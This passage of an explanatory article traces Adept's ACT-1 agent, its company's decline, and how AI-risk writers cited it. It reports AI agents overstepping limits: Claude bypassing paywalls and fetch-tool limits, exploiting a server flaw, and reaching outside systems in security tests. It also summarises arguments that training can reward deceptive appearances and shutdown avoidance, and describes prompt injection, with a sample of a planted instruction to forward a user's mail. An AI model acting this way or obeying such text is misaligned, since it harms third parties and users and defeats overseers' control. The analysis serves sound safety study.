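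Cost is a separate obstacle, since few people would pay hundreds of dollars to have an agent file an expense claim. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempted OSWorld 2.0 task and completed about a fifth of them, so each completed task cost about $350.

A year after Lee, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) also used the phrase "dead end", but to argue that larger models and more computing would not produce agents that could handle real interfaces. The company has an interest in the question, and it cited as evidence the 20.6% completion rate, which other models more than doubled within five months. Its other observation, that agents avoid the interface when they can, is better supported. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, APIs and files, and Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those methods and the screen.

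Lee's article was accurate about the products of mid-2025, and its argument still seems strong for a quick purchase on a familiar website. The argument is much weaker for long office jobs that involve several programs, which Adept had set out to automate.

### What became of Adept

Adept did not last long enough to benefit from any of this. By March 2023 it had raised $415 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion, and it turned to large companies as customers. This was a reasonable response to the reliability problem, because a company repeats the same workflows thousands of times, so Adept could tune its agent to them and ignore the rest of the web. Its 95% figure for ACT-2 came from workflows of this kind.

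*Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the startup could not keep paying for its own large models without raising more money. It had planned to release a complete agent product in 2024, but it also explored a sale to several companies, including Meta. In June of that year, Amazon hired about two-thirds of the staff, including Luan, and licensed Adept's models and data. The licence was non-exclusive, so the remaining employees could keep using the technology. The companies did not disclose the price. Luan's group joined an Amazon team building agents to automate work in software.

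In March 2025, Amazon released Nova Act, a browser agent for software developers. Amazon encouraged developers to divide a workflow into short commands and make each one dependable, instead of giving the agent the whole job in one sentence. This was a retreat from ACT-1's single typed request, but it fits Luan's strict definition of an agent.

Splitting a task into short commands that code can check makes it more likely to succeed. Suppose the ten-click task is split into five commands of two clicks each, and ordinary code checks each result and retries a failed command once. If each click succeeds 95% of the time, a command works the first time about 90% of the time and within two tries about 99% of the time, so all five succeed in about 95% of runs, up from 60%. The method works only if code can detect the failures and the steps are safe to repeat. It also requires somebody who can write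 the code, a requirement Adept had hoped to remove.

Adept's timing explains its end better than any flaw in its idea. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all later built agents that operate software through the screen, and the best of them now do short tasks about as well as people do. But four months after the Amazon deal, the leading screen-based model completed only 14.9% of OSWorld's tasks. Unless Adept's unreleased technology was far ahead of everyone else's, a general product launched in 2024 would have failed most of the time.

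The cost of training made Adept's early start fatal. Anthropic and OpenAI could add computer use to models that already earned money from chat and programming, while Adept had to pay for general-purpose models mainly to build an agent. In March 2024 Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic, nearly ten times what Adept had raised in total. Adept could have saved money by building on another company's model, but no model on sale in 2022 or 2023 could operate a screen dependably, so Adept would still have had to survive on narrow, carefully prepared workflows until one could.

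## How did writers on AI risk use Adept as an example?

Writers on AI risk mostly gave Adept a sentence or two. They cited ACT-1 as a sign that language models would soon act as well as write, and they worried mainly about the more capable systems that might follow. Adept itself had acknowledged some of the danger.

### Adept's own safety plan

In its ACT-1 announcement, Adept wrote that such systems could do harm "if misused or misaligned with user preferences". It planned to address misalignment, here meaning that the agent does something its user did not want, with "large-scale human feedback". It would judge its models by how well they satisfied users, and keep checking as people came to rely on the product. To address misuse, where someone gives the agent a harmful task, it planned "careful, staged deployment" and some unnamed machine-learning techniques.

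Adept also presented the product as keeping people in control. At its launch, Adept had called its approach a path to general intelligence that puts people "in the driver's seat", and Motamedi contrasted Adept with companies that wanted machines to outperform humans. Adept stated this intent but did not explain at which points ACT-1 would stop and wait for its user's approval.

The plan also left out everyone except the user. Someone looking for a cheap refrigerator might be happy with an agent that sent the same low offer to 200 sellers. A company that measured only user satisfaction would count this as a success, even though the sellers would not be happy.

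### When feedback rewards appearances

The most serious challenge to Adept's remedy came in a paper that mentions ACT-1 only in passing. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) asked how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come to pursue goals its makers did not intend. AGI here means AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. To make the question concrete, they assumed that a developer first trains one large model on a broad body of data, then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) across many kinds of computer task. RLHF trains the model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgements of its behaviour.

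They wrote that this recipe combined elements of the techniques behind GPT-4, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and ACT-1, and assumed that the resulting system would be far more capable than all three. This does not establish that Adept trained ACT-1 with RLHF, since Adept had announced human feedback as a goal but never published its training method. Still, ACT-1 was an obvious example of a model that did computer tasks.

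Their argument begins with the fact that people can reward only what they notice. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding it, and the human judges rewarded it. Language models do something similar when they produce text that scores highly under a learned reward but people rate badly.

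The same error can easily occur in office work. Suppose a company pays people to rate spreadsheets. A rater who sees a tidy column of plausible totals may approve it without checking the formulas, and training will then reinforce whatever method produced it. Soon after the ACT-1 demonstration, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge raised a closely related problem. Someone who doesn't know how to use Excel can't tell whether the agent has used it correctly, and may simply trust it. Adept had promised to turn beginners into power users, so the customers it most wanted to help would also give the least informative feedback.

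Ngo and colleagues then considered a more capable model that can work out which mistakes its supervisors look for. Such a model could cut corners only where people don't check. Punishing the misconduct that supervisors catch might stop it, or might teach the model to misbehave in ways they miss, and the two outcomes would look the same to them. Later in the argument, the model acquires goals that persist outside training and pursues them by gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

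The first step has experimental support, but the last steps are conjecture, as the paper acknowledged when it defended reasoning about dangers that nobody has yet clearly observed. For computer tasks, a program can often check the result directly, for instance by looking for the new record in a customer database. This is only a partial remedy, because agents also exploit bugs in automatic checks, and no program can settle whether a house suits a particular family. Human feedback would probably have helped Adept remove obvious errors, but it was a weaker defence against errors that users could not see.

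### Four characteristics of agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) instead used ACT-1 as evidence that systems with more agency were getting close to public use. It listed ACT-1 with WebGPT, ChatGPT's plug-ins and AutoGPT, a program that chained calls to GPT-4. The paper described ACT-1 as a system in development that "purportedly can perform an arbitrary task on your computer", such as finding and buying an item online.

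The caveat was justified because none of Adept's six videos showed a purchase and Adept had written only that it was making progress towards "arbitrary things on a computer".

Chan and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree and named four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. They did not score ACT-1, but their definitions can be applied to the Redfin video. According to press coverage reposted on cur.at, the user asked for a house in Houston "that works for a family of 4", and ACT-1 changed the search settings until a match appeared.

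| Characteristic | Meaning | The Houston search |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so | High: the user gave a wish and a budget, and no steps |
| Directness of impact | Its actions affect the world with no person in between | Low: the search produced a listing, which the user could ignore |
| Goal-directedness | It acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective | Moderate: it kept adjusting the search, but only part of the request was measurable |
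| Long-term planning | Its decisions depend on one another, or look far ahead | Fairly low: each choice shaped the next page, but the task was short |

The Craigslist demonstration, in which ACT-1 wrote to a seller through Gmail, scores much higher on directness of impact than the Redfin one. The model was the same, and the main difference was the environment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, similarly argues that people use "more agentic" for a stronger model, better surrounding software, a longer task or access to a more consequential environment, and that a single scale of autonomy hides which of these has changed.

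Chan and colleagues had broader harms in mind than a botched email. They distinguished agency from bugs, and some of their examples involve software that does exactly what its owner wants. They cited evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. An agent for house-hunters could conceivably have a similar effect if millions of buyers used it, because a slight tendency to favour certain neighbourhoods could shift prices there even if every individual search went well. Chan and colleagues also warned that such systems could weaken communities' power to govern themselves and concentrate power in a few hands. They insisted that the people who build and deploy the systems remain responsible.

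They predicted that training larger models on more data would probably produce noticeably more agentic systems, but did not claim that systems of much greater agency than ACT-1 would arrive soon. Systems have since become more agentic, and now attempt office tasks that take hundreds of steps. In *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, other researchers used the same four characteristics to explain which risks are specific to agents. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on what it wrote.

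### A "cool demo" and a call for human checks

The early reaction on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, was muted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, posted Adept's announcement there on the day it appeared, and it received four comments. In the thread, *act 1 transformer for actions*, Kokotajlo called ACT-1 "very much just a cool demo", not much better than WebGPT and unsurprising. One participant advised against specialising in interface design, but said the advice was based mostly on views about how fast AI would advance, not on Adept specifically.

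A more worried commenter wrote that ACT-1 seemed to have access to the user's computers, "or at least browsers", and asked whether that implied far more opportunities for malicious actions. The thread also contains a call to reopen the debate on AI boxing, which means isolating an AI system from the outside world to limit the damage it can do.

Kokotajlo was discussing how capable the model was, while the commenter was discussing how much it could access, so both could be right. Unlike WebGPT, ACT-1 could send messages. It worked through a Chrome extension, so it had less access than the commenter first suggested, but that is still a lot for anyone who uses a browser for their email, bank account and work files.

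By July 2023, after the release of GPT-4, many more companies were building agents. That month Anna Tong and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters interviewed about two dozen entrepreneurs, investors and AI experts for an article that Carrier Management republished. They presented Adept as a well-funded example and described its Salesforce video. Developers in the article said that an agent with full access to a computer or to payment details could accidentally wipe a drive or buy the wrong thing. They were talking about agents in general, which at the time often froze or made nonsensical suggestions, and the article reports no such accident involving Adept.

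The article also quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who feared that advanced future agents might form unexpected goals of their own. He said that "without a human in the loop that checks every action", they might commit crimes or hurt people. Bengio was not speaking of Adept, but such checks would have made its product less useful, because a Salesforce job of ten clicks would need ten approvals, which could take as much effort as doing the clicking. Checking every action makes more sense for a system that might deceive its user than for one that might order the wrong refrigerator. Even then, a person who approves hundreds of harmless clicks in a row is likely to stop checking them.

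### Safeguards in the later products

As a compromise, OpenAI had people check only the actions that mattered most. According to OpenAI, Operator asked for confirmation before steps with outside effects and required the user to watch it work on especially sensitive sites, including email. It refused some tasks altogether, such as banking transactions. Under these rules, the user would have had to watch ACT-1 write to the Craigslist seller and explicitly approve the message.

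OpenAI sorted the dangers into misuse, mistakes by the model, and "frontier risks", which included an AI copying itself or helping with biological weapons. The first two match Adept's categories fairly closely. OpenAI tested for the third and found no added risk compared with GPT-4o, the underlying model.

OpenAI and Anthropic also warned of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, diverting it from its user's request. Adept's 2022 statement did not mention this danger, and neither of the statement's categories fits it well, because the user means no harm and the model may be following an instruction it treats as legitimate. ACT-1's demonstrations show why this matters. If an agent reads advertisements written by strangers and can also send email, a seller could hide an instruction in a listing to forward the user's recent messages.

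OpenAI reported that its model detected all but one of the injections in an early internal test, and the company added a second model to pause Operator when something suspicious appeared on screen. Attackers can keep trying, though, so even a high success rate leaves a risk. If an agent resists 99% of planted instructions, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

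Anthropic argued that releasing computer use early was safer. It thought the feature mainly let Claude apply skills it already had, so the main concern was present-day harm. It wanted to find the problems in October 2024, while its models still needed only the second level of its safety precautions, rather than wait and first give control of a computer to a much more dangerous model.

Anthropic's argument for gradual release is stronger than Adept's single phrase about staged deployment. It is partly persuasive, because mistakes by a weak agent do less harm than mistakes by a strong one. But the benefit depends on somebody noticing the mistakes and on the fixes still working in later models. An early release also encourages customers to depend on the feature and competitors to hurry, and Anthropic's argument doesn't address those risks.

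### What has gone wrong so far

The first recorded mishaps were trivial. While Anthropic was filming its 2024 launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

The incidents of 2026 were more serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

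Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations involved and gave limited detail, so outsiders can do little to check that judgement. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This was a form of the boxing that the LessWrong thread had raised four years earlier.

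Several of these cases fit Chan and colleagues' idea of underspecification. Somebody gave Claude a goal without listing every acceptable way to reach it, and Claude chose a way its developers did not want. The cases fit Adept's plan less well, because the people affected included website owners who had never used Claude. They are also only partly evidence about computer-use agents, because an agent that works entirely through code could also get past the limits of a page-fetching tool.

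Anthropic considered another set of incidents much worse. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Human error played a large part. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

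The investigation also shows how far practice has moved from Bengio's check on every action. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person working full time would need more than 75 years to read just the flagged transcripts at one minute each. The wider search found no other cases as severe, but that finding depends largely on one Claude model's ability to recognise misconduct by another.

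Researchers now measure prompt injection as a standard weakness of agents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for staging attacks on agents, scores browser agents on how often they complete ordinary tasks and how often an indirect attack succeeds. The first score matters because an agent that refused to do anything would resist every attack. The attacks include stealing saved payment details, sending spam and spreading phishing links. A successful attack in a test shows that the agent is vulnerable, not that a real user has lost money.

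The larger harms remain predictions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can use, describes structural risks as mostly theoretical. One such risk is that many similar agents could act at once and destabilise a critical sector. No AI system has taken control from people in the way Ngo and colleagues feared, but this is only weak evidence against their argument, which concerned systems much more capable than those of 2022. The 2026 incidents do not confirm their argument either, because an agent can work around a paywall to finish its assigned task without having a hidden goal.
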